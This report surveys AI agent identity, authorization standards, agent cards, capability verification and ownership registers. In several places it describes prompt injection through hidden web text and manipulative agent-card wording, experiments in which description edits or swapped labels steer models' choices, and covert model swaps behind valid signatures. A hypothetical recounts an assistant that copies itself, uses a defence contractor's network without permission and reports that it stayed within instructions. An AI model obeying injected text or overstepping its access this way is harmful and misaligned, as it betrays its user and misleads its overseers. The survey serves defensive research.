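Even with a valid approval, purchases can exceed an overall spending limit. Suppose Operator X runs two copies of Ana's agent to search faster, and each finds a €350 ticket on a different airline at the same moment. Each purchase is below €400, so both could go through if nobody compares them. *Provable Authority* would prevent this by reserving the money against Ana's overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. This requires checking every purchase against a shared record, so a token that the agent can restrict and pass on without contacting anyone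 would not be enough.

### Identifiers without a central provider

Some researchers would prefer agents not to depend on an OpenID provider or a card network. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue that no central registrar could keep up with how quickly people can copy and retire agents across many platforms that don't trust one another. They use decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which anyone can create from a public key without asking permission. Each DID leads to a document, kept in a shared registry that is usually a blockchain, which lists the agent's public keys and the addresses where others can reach it. The agent proves the DID is its own by signing with the matching private key.

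A DID by itself contains no information about Operator X or Ana. That information comes from verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder of the identifier. An issuer signs the credential, the holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it. For instance, Operator X's auditor could state in a signed credential that the company runs this agent. The agent would show the credential to the airline, which would verify the auditor's signature and check the registry for a revocation by the auditor.

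The trust anchor for the identifier is the key, which proves only that the agent controls that identifier. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can create valid DIDs at almost no cost, so DIDs alone wouldn't stop a Sybil attack. For any other fact, the trust anchor is whoever issued the credential. The airline no longer has to trust one central provider, but it has to decide which auditors and other issuers to believe. A small airline may find that harder than accepting Visa's judgment.

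Verifiable credentials are better for privacy. An OpenID provider can keep a central log of the websites Ana's agent has visited, while an agent that holds its own credentials can show each website only the facts that site needs. Anonymous credentials would add more privacy by proving a right or status without identifying the holder or linking separate uses. South and colleagues still recommend combining the two systems, because companies already have well-tested software for renewing and revoking OpenID tokens and restricting them to one recipient. They would put a verifiable credential inside the agent-ID token, where a service could read or ignore it.

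### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, has not yet approved any of the methods designed for agents as a standard. Anyone can submit a draft, which a working group may then adopt and revise before the IETF decides whether to approve it. Web Bot Auth is at the working-group stage (Meunier and Major's draft of September 1), although companies have been using it since 2025. A related proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish its identity, its agent's purpose and the agent's expected rate of requests along with its keys.

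OAuth is nearly twenty years old and used across the internet, but its designers built it for other kinds of software. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth working group held a series of online meetings in September to examine whether its long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement, and scheduled more for October.

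Flanagan reports that at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group held a joint session with Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), a group that works on identities for running software. One topic was the client identifier, the label by which OAuth recognises an application. Participants hadn't always been clear about whether it identifies the software or one instance of it. The difference matters little for a calendar application, but an airline that wants to block one misbehaving copy of Operator X's agent needs to know whether blocking the identifier would block every copy.

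Several proposals now overlap. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The WIMSE group is also working on an AI Identity Management System. Flanagan sorts the proposals by function, such as expressing what the agent is trying to accomplish, establishing its identity, or deciding whether to allow an action. On this view, some may be able to work together.

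Another proposal, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI), describes how an agent could get access to an outside service without an administrator setting it up first. The service would agree once to trust the platform that hosts the agents, and the platform would then vouch for each agent with a signed statement. The service would still decide what each agent could do. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, and it covers only agents that act in their own name, so it wouldn't help Ana's agent show that she had sent it.

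The November meeting also included a session called AUDIT, on records of what agents have done. Kühlewind (2026) explains in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that agents acting for users across several services and organisations are difficult to audit and hold accountable. The IETF declined Kühlewind's first request for a session on July 6. The one in November was a "birds of a feather" session, an exploratory meeting held before any working group exists. Its agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of the work. Judging by an earlier IETF draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), the aim is to let an investigator reconstruct the whole chain from a user's intention to the agent's action, including each delegation. For a disputed ticket, the records from Operator X, the comparison company and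 the airline would have to fit together.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed agent identity on its cybersecurity blog. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) discussed the design of identity systems in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on agents' identity, authentication and authorization. A blog post doesn't give developers the detailed requirements that a technical standard would.

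### What a valid signature leaves unproved

Suppose every check succeeds when Ana's agent books her flight. The airline then knows that somebody with Operator X's private key signed the request and that Ana's token permits the purchase, but not whether the agent is honest. Meunier and Major state that a valid Web Bot Auth signature shows neither who operates the agent nor whether it is benign. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly.

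The signature also doesn't show that the agent is still under its operator's control. An attacker could influence the agent without stealing the private key, by hiding text in a web page that instructs visiting agents to choose a particular fare. This attack is known as prompt injection. If Ana's agent follows the instruction, its software will sign the booking as usual, and the airline will see nothing wrong. Ana's token limits the damage, because the attacker can't make the agent spend €4,000, but the agent could still pay €390 for a worse flight than the one at €310.

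The airline also can't tell which model is making the decisions. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator that registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one. The key and credentials stay the same, so every signature is still valid. Checking the computer wouldn't necessarily reveal the swap. SPIFFE, a standard that companies use to give running software short-lived identities, can confirm which machine or software container is running, but not which model is inside it. SPIFFE also depends on control of the infrastructure, as South points out, so one company can't easily use it to check another's agent.

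An operator could include a digest of the model in the agent's credentials, but somebody would still have to confirm that the running model matched it. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with a recorded profile to detect a replacement. The test would have to distinguish a replaced model from ordinary variation and allow for updates that the operator has announced. A replacement could also match the profile until it had a chance to steal.

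## How do agents make their abilities and rules known, and can the claims be checked?

Before Ana's agent can check who runs a comparison agent, it has to find one. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, uses "discovery" to mean finding a suitable tool or agent and learning enough about it to interact with it. Discovery can happen before a task begins, if Operator X writes the address of its preferred comparison agent into its software. It can also happen during the task, if Ana's agent searches for an agent that compares fares.

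The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is a standard for passing work between agents. It relies on agent cards. A company publishes its agent's card at a fixed location on its own domain, where anyone who knows the domain can fetch it. Agents can also find cards through a registry, or Operator X can enter the details by hand. According to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, manual entry works well for partners who already know each other, but somebody may have to update the settings when the other agent's card changes.

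### What an agent card contains

Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields for the card, eight of which are required. The table follows the definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, and the entries for the comparison agent are invented.

| Field | Compulsory? | What the comparison agent's card might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Yes | "Fare Finder"; "Compares air fares across 40 airlines" |
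| Supported interfaces | Yes | The addresses that accept requests, in order of preference, and the A2A version each one uses |
| Version | Yes | 2.3.0 |
| Capabilities | Yes | Can send partial results as it works; has an extended card |
| Default input and output modes (two fields) | Yes | Accepts plain text; returns structured data |
| Skills | Yes | "Compare fares", with a description, keywords and a sample request |
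| Provider | No | The comparison company's name and website |
| Security schemes and security requirements | No | Accepts OAuth logins; requires permission to search fares |
| Signatures | No | The company's digital signature on the card |
| Documentation and icon addresses | No | Links to a manual and a logo |

The name "capabilities" is slightly misleading, because that field describes features of the connection. The "skills" field lists what the agent can do for a customer. Google Cloud defines a skill as something "the agent is likely to succeed at", but the card has no field for stating how likely success is.

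The provider field is optional, so a valid card can leave out who runs the agent. The card also has no field for the underlying model or the agent's governing policy, although a company can add its own extensions. The company chooses the version number, which could stay at 2.3.0 even after the company replaces the model.

Only agents that take on work need a card. Ana's agent can hire the comparison agent without publishing one, so the comparison agent can learn about its customer only from a token or a signature, if at all.

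A company can also keep a fuller "extended" card for callers who log in. The public card shows that the extended card exists and how to log in. Ana's agent then logs in and requests the extended card, which might list skills reserved for paying customers. The A2A Project gives reasons to restrict some details, such as the address of an internal agent or the description of a sensitive skill, which an attacker might find useful. However, the extended card needn't contain anything extra. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, which documents the company's agents, describes two addresses for an agent's card that both return the same card.

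Ordinary software uses some of the card. According to an Agentic AI Foundation guide, a client goes down the list of interfaces, uses the first one it supports, and stops if it supports none. But a model usually chooses between two agents that both offer to compare fares. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how an agent that delegates work fetches the candidates' cards, adds their descriptions to the text its model is reading, and lets the model pick without human review.

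### Registries

If Ana's agent doesn't know of any comparison agents, it needs a directory, such as an A2A registry, which lets clients search agents' cards by skill, keyword or provider. But according to *Agent Discovery in A2A*, A2A doesn't define a standard way to query a registry, so software written for one may not work with another.

Directories of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers list tools rather than agents. Each listing gives the tool's name, a description and its inputs, such as two airports and a date for a fare search. An agent can learn from this how to call the tool, but not how often the tool returns the right answer. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, finds that neither MCP tool listings nor A2A cards have a place for reliability, the conditions under which it gets worse, the evidence for the reliability claim, or a date after which the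 claim needs rechecking.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is modeled on the system that turns domain names into network addresses. As *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (2025) describes it, an agent submits a registration request, a registration authority validates it, and a certificate authority issues a certificate. Other agents can then search by ability, even if they use different protocols. The paper lists ANS as a proof of concept. Unlike a card on a company's own website, ANS includes an outside check on who is registering. That would help against impostors, but it wouldn't stop a genuine company from exaggerating what its agent can do.

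*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a search service that gets a list of trusted registries from a central root, copies the agent cards they hold, and drops agents that are expired, revoked or untrusted before it answers a query. Ana's agent would see a shorter and probably safer list. Whoever maintained the root would have considerable power over which agents got work.

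Some registries use a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. ERC-8004 has three registries, which hold agents' identities, feedback on them, and the results of checks. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, consider it too limited for commerce and propose keeping each agent's full description on an ordinary server and a short digest of it on the blockchain. Anyone can detect a later edit to the description because it will no longer match the digest. A description that was false from the start would still match, so they also want to verify agents' claimed abilities and put proof of the result on the blockchain. The value of that proof depends on how good the verification was.

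### What a signed card proves

The comparison company can sign its card, which shows that the text is authentic. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a signed card can still make false claims about the agent's skills or include instructions designed to influence the model that reads it.

One real example is a card for an agent called Einstein. The card mixed ordinary marketing claims, such as 94.7% accuracy, with a statement that for certain requests "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A person would probably dismiss this as advertising, but a model choosing an agent might treat it as guidance. A signature on the card would only have confirmed that the text was authentic.

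A company can also publish a false card in good faith. Mittal gives the example of an agent that offers to summarise the indemnification clauses of contracts. It runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track which party indemnifies which. The agent that delegated the task receives a well-organised summary that mixes up the parties, gets no error message, and puts the mistake into the final document. Mittal calls this failure "confident-wrong".

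Such mistakes accumulate when agents hire other agents. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

Mittal expects unverifiable claims to damage the market as well as individual customers. The argument comes from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of a "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose half of all comparison agents find the cheapest fare 95% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, but all their cards contain the same claim. If Ana's agent chooses one at random, it can expect a success rate of 77.5%, so it has no reason to pay any of them more than that rate is worth. The good agents cost more to run but earn no more, so some of their owners switch to cheaper models or leave. The average success rate then falls, and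 customers become willing to pay even less. This argument is theoretical, and Mittal doesn't offer measurements of a real agent market.

### Descriptions that win the job

Experiments show that a change of wording can decide which tool or agent a model picks. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of tools that worked identically and edited the description of one. They ran each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour whichever tool comes first. One edit added a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and said to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then called the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Combining several edits raised the ratio from about 7.5 to one to more than 11 to one.

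Less blatant claims also increased a tool's use. GPT-4.1 used a tool over four times as often as an otherwise identical tool when it was described as actively maintained, and 43% more often when the description named Google as the developer. Naming Google made no real difference to how often Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, used the tool.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, ran a similar test with agent cards and 106 requests to book flights. When one card described its agent in positive terms and the other in negative terms, two older models picked the positive one about 98% of the time. Few companies would publish a negative description of their own agent, but even when both descriptions had a similar tone, the models chose the slightly more positive one 84% of the time on average.

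Newer models may be less easily swayed by praise, but unverified labels can still mislead them. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a lead agent divided work among four others, one of which had a risky goal. The lead models included GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. The lead agent could see labels stating whether each of the others belonged to its own model family. When the researchers swapped these labels, the lead agent obtained the risky agent's response nearly three times as often. Of the three defences they tested, hiding the labels helped most consistently. A false label can be worse than no label, which is a reason to be careful about unverified disclosure.

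Companies have an incentive to write descriptions that appeal to models. In *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni), Cloudflare describes a way to measure how visible a brand is to AI models and agents, and warns that a business is effectively offline if its customers' agents can't see it. Honest companies will presumably use such measurements to make their descriptions clearer, but other companies could use them just as well to find out which exaggerations attract agents.

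A second model can screen cards before the first one reads them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues made ten manipulated copies of each of 60 harmless cards, one for each type of attack they had identified. The best screening model caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals. Results on cards from the open internet depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the untrustworthy cards and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the harmless ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all the untrustworthy cards but wrongly flagged 45.7% of the harmless ones. Screening judges only the text, so a modest and plausible card for an incompetent agent would pass.

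### Four ways to check a capability claim

Ana's agent needs evidence from outside the card to judge whether the comparison agent works well. It could test the agent, rely on someone else's test, check the agent's record, or ask for proof of which model is running.

**Test tasks.** Ana's agent could ask for fares on a route it has already looked up, then compare the answers. Mittal calls such a task a challenge. Good challenges take a lot of work to design, and every customer has to repeat that work. A few successes prove little. An agent that is right only 86% of the time would pass 20 tests in a row about one time in 20. A dishonest company that recognised the tests could answer them with a strong model and use a cheap one for everything else.

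Tests also go out of date, because the company can replace the model the next day without changing anything on the card. Asking a second agent for comparison doesn't entirely solve the problem, because agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

**Third-party evaluation.** An independent evaluator could test the agent once and issue a signed attestation, which the agent would show to every customer. Customers would not each have to test the agent, but they would have to trust the evaluator. The company being evaluated might pay for a good result, or the evaluator might choose tests that favor the company. Mittal proposes that evaluators publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, and that they record every attestation in a public log. Evaluators could also post a bond that they would forfeit to a harmed customer if a repeat test showed inflated results.

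Some abilities are hard to test repeatably, so customers would still have to trust the evaluator's word about them. The tests may also measure the wrong thing. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) argue that current benchmarks mostly measure technical capability, accuracy and task completion, while reliability in real use remains poorly understood. For example, a comparison agent with an excellent score might still fail when an airline redesigns its website.

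**Reputation.** Customers could report how each job turned out, and Ana's agent could consult those reports. They describe real work instead of artificial tests, but somebody has to collect them and keep out fake ones. One company could create many fake customers to praise its agent, which is another form of Sybil attack. A new agent has no record, and a company with a bad record can start again under a new name unless its identity is hard to replace.

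Confident mistakes make reputation especially unreliable, because customers can't report errors they don't notice. If the comparison agent misses a €280 fare and returns one at €310, Ana may still be satisfied. A record built up by last year's model is also weak evidence of how well this year's will perform.

**Hardware attestation.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. When the program loads, the processor calculates a digest of it and signs the digest with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. If the program includes the model, a customer can check that the running model is the one the company named. Goenka and colleagues include these environments in their design for verifying agents' work.

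This is the only one of the four methods that could directly expose a secret change of model, but it doesn't measure ability. It also requires suitable hardware and the cooperation of whoever runs the model. If the comparison company rents its model from a large developer, the developer would have to provide the attestation. The agent's instructions and tools may lie outside the protected program, in which case the company could change them without changing the model's digest. Flaws in the hardware are another risk, especially since a dishonest operator may have physical access to the machine.

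Hardware attestation is more useful when combined with an evaluation. An evaluator could test a model and sign the result along with the model's digest. The hardware would then show that the agent was running the tested model. If the digest also covered the agent's instructions and tools, the evaluation would apply to the whole agent. But the company would then need a new evaluation after every update, which companies that update their agents weekly may not accept.

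As a compromise, Mittal proposes that evidence expire after a set period (30 days in one example) or whenever the version changes. That works if companies announce their updates. Otherwise, customers have to notice that results are getting worse.

These methods can improve the market without being perfect. In Mittal's model, a company gains g by exaggerating and bears a cost c to keep up the pretence through tests, evaluations and repeated dealings. When c is greater than g, the company does better by being honest. For fare comparisons, g is small, so a few spot checks may be enough. An agent that handles a company's payments would justify much more checking.

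### The rules an agent follows

An agent that can do a job well may still do it in somebody else's interest, so Ana and the airline may want to know what policy governs it.

Some developers publish behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anyone can test a model against such a document, but it describes intended behaviour, so the airline can't tell from it whether the agent will comply. Company-wide safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are even less relevant to Ana's booking, because they mostly concern how a company manages severe risks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found references to such frameworks for 15 of its 30 agents.

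Operators add their own instructions, which they usually keep secret. Operator X might tell its agent to prefer airlines that pay X a commission. Ana and the airlines that don't pay would want to know this, but they can't see the instructions. Sometimes no single company knows all the rules. HubSpot, for instance, lets businesses build agents by filling in prewritten instructions. According to the Index, HubSpot can't anticipate every way businesses will use these agents, and the businesses can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

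Operator X could publish a cryptographic digest of its instructions while keeping the text secret. An auditor who later read the text could confirm that Operator X hadn't rewritten it after a complaint. In the meantime, the airline couldn't tell from the digest whether the agent favours its competitors.

In a paper for the Cloud Security Alliance, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) suggest that agents use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they comply with a policy. A zero-knowledge proof is a form of selective disclosure that shows a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This suits rules that software can check by calculation, such as Ana's spending limit. Proving that an agent had acted in its customer's best interests would be much harder, because someone would first have to define those interests precisely.

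Spending and action limits are the easiest rules for a counterparty, such as an airline, to verify. They appear in the agent's signed token, and software outside the model enforces them, so the counterparty doesn't have to trust the operator's description of its agent.

Some operators also publish rules about how their agents treat websites. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. In the Index, the operators of six agents explicitly said their crawlers respect these requests, while 16 agents had no clear public statement about robots.txt, tests meant to block bots, or how they access websites. A website can check a promise to obey robots.txt only if it recognises the visitor. Perplexity publishes the names its bots use, but Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic names to evade blocks.

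### How much agents disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* remains the most detailed survey of what companies publish about their agents. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each was available to the public by December 31, 2025, could carry out tasks with little supervision, and was either widely used or made by a major developer. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including its price and emergency stop. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, although only four companies sent substantive comments.

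The researchers used public information and companies' replies, and didn't test the agents. An empty entry therefore means that they found no public information, though the company may have done the work without publishing it. Of the 1,350 entries, 227 were empty. These included 135 of the 240 entries on safety, or more than half.

Information was missing for 66% of the safety entries for agents that automate office work, 60% of those for browser agents and 44% of those for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety entries. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information for one.

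Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document in which a developer reports a system's risks and how it tested them. Other developers may have published tests of the underlying model, but not of the agent built on it. Companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the Index documents outside testing for only three. Nine agents came with scores on tests of ability. The Index suggests that this imbalance could be a mild form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad principles but little of the evidence outsiders need to judge the risk.

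Few of the agents were easy for websites to identify, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Twenty agents supported MCP, but only six, all business products, supported A2A. A consumer's agent therefore cannot yet rely on finding an agent card.

Two counts from 2026 suggest that cards are also rare on the wider internet. In one, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. The search would have missed cards in private registries. Two people independently read all 310 cards and, after discussing a few disagreements, judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They judged only the text, so a "harmless" card could still belong to an agent that can't do what it offers.

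In August, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found agent cards from 65 organisations in a catalogue of 22,341. Software that follows the standard could read only ten. Some of the others put information in the wrong format, and some had nothing at the standard location. API Evangelist attributes this to a lack of feedback, because companies get no reply when they publish a card and there is no registry or automatic check to report errors. Companies with good technical practices in other areas did worse, apparently because they adopted cards early and nobody told them when the standard changed.

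Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of signed agent traffic. Galilee and colleagues report that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that haven't changed since their last visit, but they don't say how many of those requests carry a signature.

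## Who owns an agent, and who should be able to find out?

Suppose Ana's agent books a flight for the wrong week and the airline refuses a refund. Ana wants to complain to the agent's owner, but "owner" could mean the operator, the principal or the developer, which holds the rights to the software. It could also mean the account holder, who pays a vendor for the model the agent uses, or whoever profits from the agent, such as a parent company that takes a share of Operator X's commissions.

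Which of these parties matters depends on why someone is asking. If an agent is flooding a website with requests, the site's owner needs to reach the operator. An airline that wants to enforce a contract needs to identify the principal, here Ana. A regulator looking into hidden commissions wants to know who profits.

An investigator who traces an agent through a model vendor's records, as with the canaries in *Who Owns This Agent?*, will find the account holder. In Ana's case, Operator X holds the account, and the vendor may have no record of her.

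Inside a company, the owner may be an employee. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity in an organisation have a designated human owner who is accountable for it. Operator X would then know whom to call when an agent fails, but the airline only needs to know which company owns the agent.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers also have a persistent and largely hidden influence on what an agent does for its user, and that the law of agency (the rules for when one person acts for another) can't yet deal with this. If the developer had trained Ana's agent to prefer a booking service the developer partly owned, a register that listed only Operator X and Ana wouldn't show the conflict of interest.

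### Agents built from several firms' parts

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues expect many agents to combine a base model from one company with fine-tuning from a second and data from a third. When such an agent fails, each company can blame the others.

*How to Count AIs* illustrates the problem with an invented case. An AI assistant offers to speed up someone's home internet connection, makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells the householder that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The main assistants report that they stayed within their instructions. Some of the other agents shut down months earlier, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

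The paper's solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Every action would carry the company's digital certificate, so a victim could trace it to the registered owners without working out which agent had done what. In July, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, put forward a similar idea for a supervised trial. (Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs an AI company.)

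Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) aren't convinced that agents need their own legal status. Existing company and liability law can hold people responsible for agents, and a new kind of legal entity might help those people shift the blame onto it. To deal with mixed components, they suggest an "agent bill of materials" that lists the models an agent uses, the tests those models have been through and the agent's provider. Ana could learn from it whose parts were in her agent, but not whose part had failed.

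### Agents without a reachable owner

Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it to run an agent on their own computer, which leaves no vendor account to trace. These agents also will not appear in a register unless the people running them choose to register them. Those people would have a reason to register if banks, shops and websites turned away unregistered agents, but someone who uses an agent only to send abusive emails may not need any of those services.

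An agent can also outlast its operator. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It might still be useful, for instance if people trusted it to settle a certain kind of dispute. They think a law requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor wouldn't be enough, because sponsors die or hide behind anonymous shell companies. The register would still list a sponsor, but nobody could reach them. Registrations that expire unless a living person renews them would at least show when this had happened.

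Leibo and colleagues suggest a remedy based on maritime law. A shipowner may be abroad and hard to sue, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or order someone to shut down its software. They also suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, much as a Roman slave owner could set aside a fund for a slave's business dealings and limit his own liability to that amount.

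Unlike a ship, though, an agent might copy itself and continue under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the "phoenix company" that people set up to escape an old company's debts. The court would need to find something the agent couldn't easily replace, and money is the obvious candidate.

Blockchain accounts make even money hard to reach. Whoever holds an account's private key controls the funds, and opening an account doesn't require a name. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, but for many cryptocurrencies no company has the power to do so. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn that an agent shut out of ordinary finance could move to cryptocurrency and build up wealth there. They consider identity checks across the whole economy too burdensome, and suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly authorises it. This could work for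 agents from large developers, but someone running an open-weight model could train the refusal out.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme that uses the same technology to make sure money is available for claims. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier, standard registration adds legal protections, and full registration requires a surety bond, which is money that somebody puts up in advance to cover claims. A victim could be paid from the bond even if the owner had disappeared. However, the agents whose owners are most likely to disappear are probably also the least likely to have a bond.

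### Three ways to hold the owner's name

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that agents should be registered in a durable public record, as companies are. A company that does business in a US state must file an address where others can deliver legal papers, so a customer can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. Private schemes bind only their members, so they can't help a stranger whom an agent harms. Under Hadfield's proposal, anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, so the state could cut off an agent's customers by revoking it.

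Hadfield argues that a register of agents has to be public because its purpose is to let people bring claims. A separate register of the most advanced AI models would be confidential to the government, since it is meant to show officials what companies are building.

A public register can easily reveal more than a claimant needs. *How to Count AIs* suggests that its register could also record each agent's authority, such as permission to spend up to $10,000, so that counterparties could check a transaction instantly. Such a register would publish the €400 limit that Ana wants to keep from the airline.

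The state could instead keep a **restricted register**, which would hold the same names but show them only to the police, regulators and people with a good reason to ask, such as a fraud victim or a journalist. Somebody would have to decide which reasons are good enough, and a victim whose request was refused would be no better off than if the register didn't exist.

Under **escrow**, a neutral body holds the name in files that nobody else can search. It releases a single name when a defined event occurs, such as a court order. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe such a design from a workshop they held in August with 25 participants. An agent registers with a third party, links itself to its principal, and receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which works like a licence plate. The airline could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for particular facts,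 such as what the agent has authority to do. If the agent caused harm, legal process could unlock the name.

This system could start without new legislation, but *How to Count AIs* gives reasons to doubt that a voluntary one would spread far enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and a money launderer's business partners would not want to check. The paper therefore proposes requiring agents to carry credentials and businesses to check them, with penalties for failing to do either. In ordinary dealings, the counterparty still would not learn the principal's name, just as a shop sees that a payment card is valid while the bank knows who holds it.

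The three designs put the risks on different people.

| Design | If an entry is wrong | If data leaks | If somebody abuses the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Anyone can accuse the person wrongly listed | Every owner is exposed from the start | Owners face harassment and fraud by strangers |
| Restricted register | The victim pursues the wrong party, and few readers are in a position to notice the mistake | One break-in exposes every owner | Owners suffer if an official snoops; victims suffer if officials refuse valid requests |
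| Escrow | An innocent person's name goes to a court or the police | Owners who used that custodian are exposed | Victims suffer if the custodian shields its paying clients; owners suffer if it releases names too readily |

Escrow depends most on the custodian. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that is run or accredited by a government, owes duties to a court or regulator, and uses open protocols so that another supplier could take over. Otherwise, the names might be lost if the custodian went bankrupt.

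### Internet domain names

For years, anyone could look up who had registered a domain name in a public directory called WHOIS. On May 17, 2018, ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, adopted emergency rules to bring its contracts into line with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as ICANN's *Advisory Statement* (2018) explains. These rules, the *Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data*, still required the companies that sell domain names (registrars) to collect the owner's details, but made them hide most personal data from anyone without a "legitimate and proportionate purpose".

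Access has worked poorly since then. In November 2023, ICANN began a two-year trial of a central service for requesting hidden data. ICANN (2026) reports that users submitted just over 3,700 requests. Registrars approved 26% and denied 55%, and the rest were partly approved or concerned data that was already public. The figures don't include the reasons for denial, so many of the denials may have been correct. But participation was voluntary, and by the end of the trial the participating registrars managed only 46% of domains, down from a peak of 60%.

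ICANN is still working on a permanent system. Its board chair, Sinha (2026), explained in a letter of March 18, *GNSO Expedited Policy Development Process (EPDP) Phase 2 Final Report*, that the board had declined to adopt 18 recommendations for the system as written. The board wants a revised version that makes participation compulsory, sets deadlines for urgent requests, provides a way to confirm that police requests are genuine, and covers domains registered through privacy services, which replace the owner's details with their own. Meanwhile, the trial service will run until November 2027. At ICANN's meeting in June, a Canadian government representative said that the new recommendations were due by February 2027.

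On May 12, ICANN added a rule that registrars must answer requests for domain owners' names within 24 hours when there is an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure. They normally have up to 30 days (Murphy, 2026, *Cops get special Whois access rights*). The new rule won't take effect until ICANN can authenticate the police. Eight years after the names disappeared from public view, investigators still don't have a dependable way to get them quickly. Anyone designing a restricted register for agents should build the access system before hiding the names.

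Domains are easier to register than agents because a domain doesn't work until a registrar sets it up, whereas an agent can run without anyone's permission. Agents can also start and stop much faster, so even a 24-hour deadline could be too slow to stop one that is causing damage.

Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, describes a bid by a group called ACF to run ".agent", a new ending for internet addresses. ACF would set rules for who could use it and require operators to pass "Know Your Agent" checks. A website could then treat a .agent address as evidence that somebody had checked the operator, although dishonest operators could avoid the checks by using .com.

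### The owners of companies

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if someone else's name is on the paperwork. In 2018, to combat money laundering, the EU required member states to let the public see who these people were.

On November 22, 2022, the EU Court of Justice struck down that requirement in two cases from Luxembourg. It accepted that fighting money laundering could justify serious intrusions into privacy, but found that opening the data to everyone went beyond what was strictly necessary. Once the data was public, anyone could keep it and pass it on, and the people it identified could do little to protect themselves against abuse. The Court also recognised that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in access.

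The EU then switched to a restricted register. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and researchers. Authorities normally have 12 working days to decide on a request. Member states had until July 10, 2026 to put these rules into national law.

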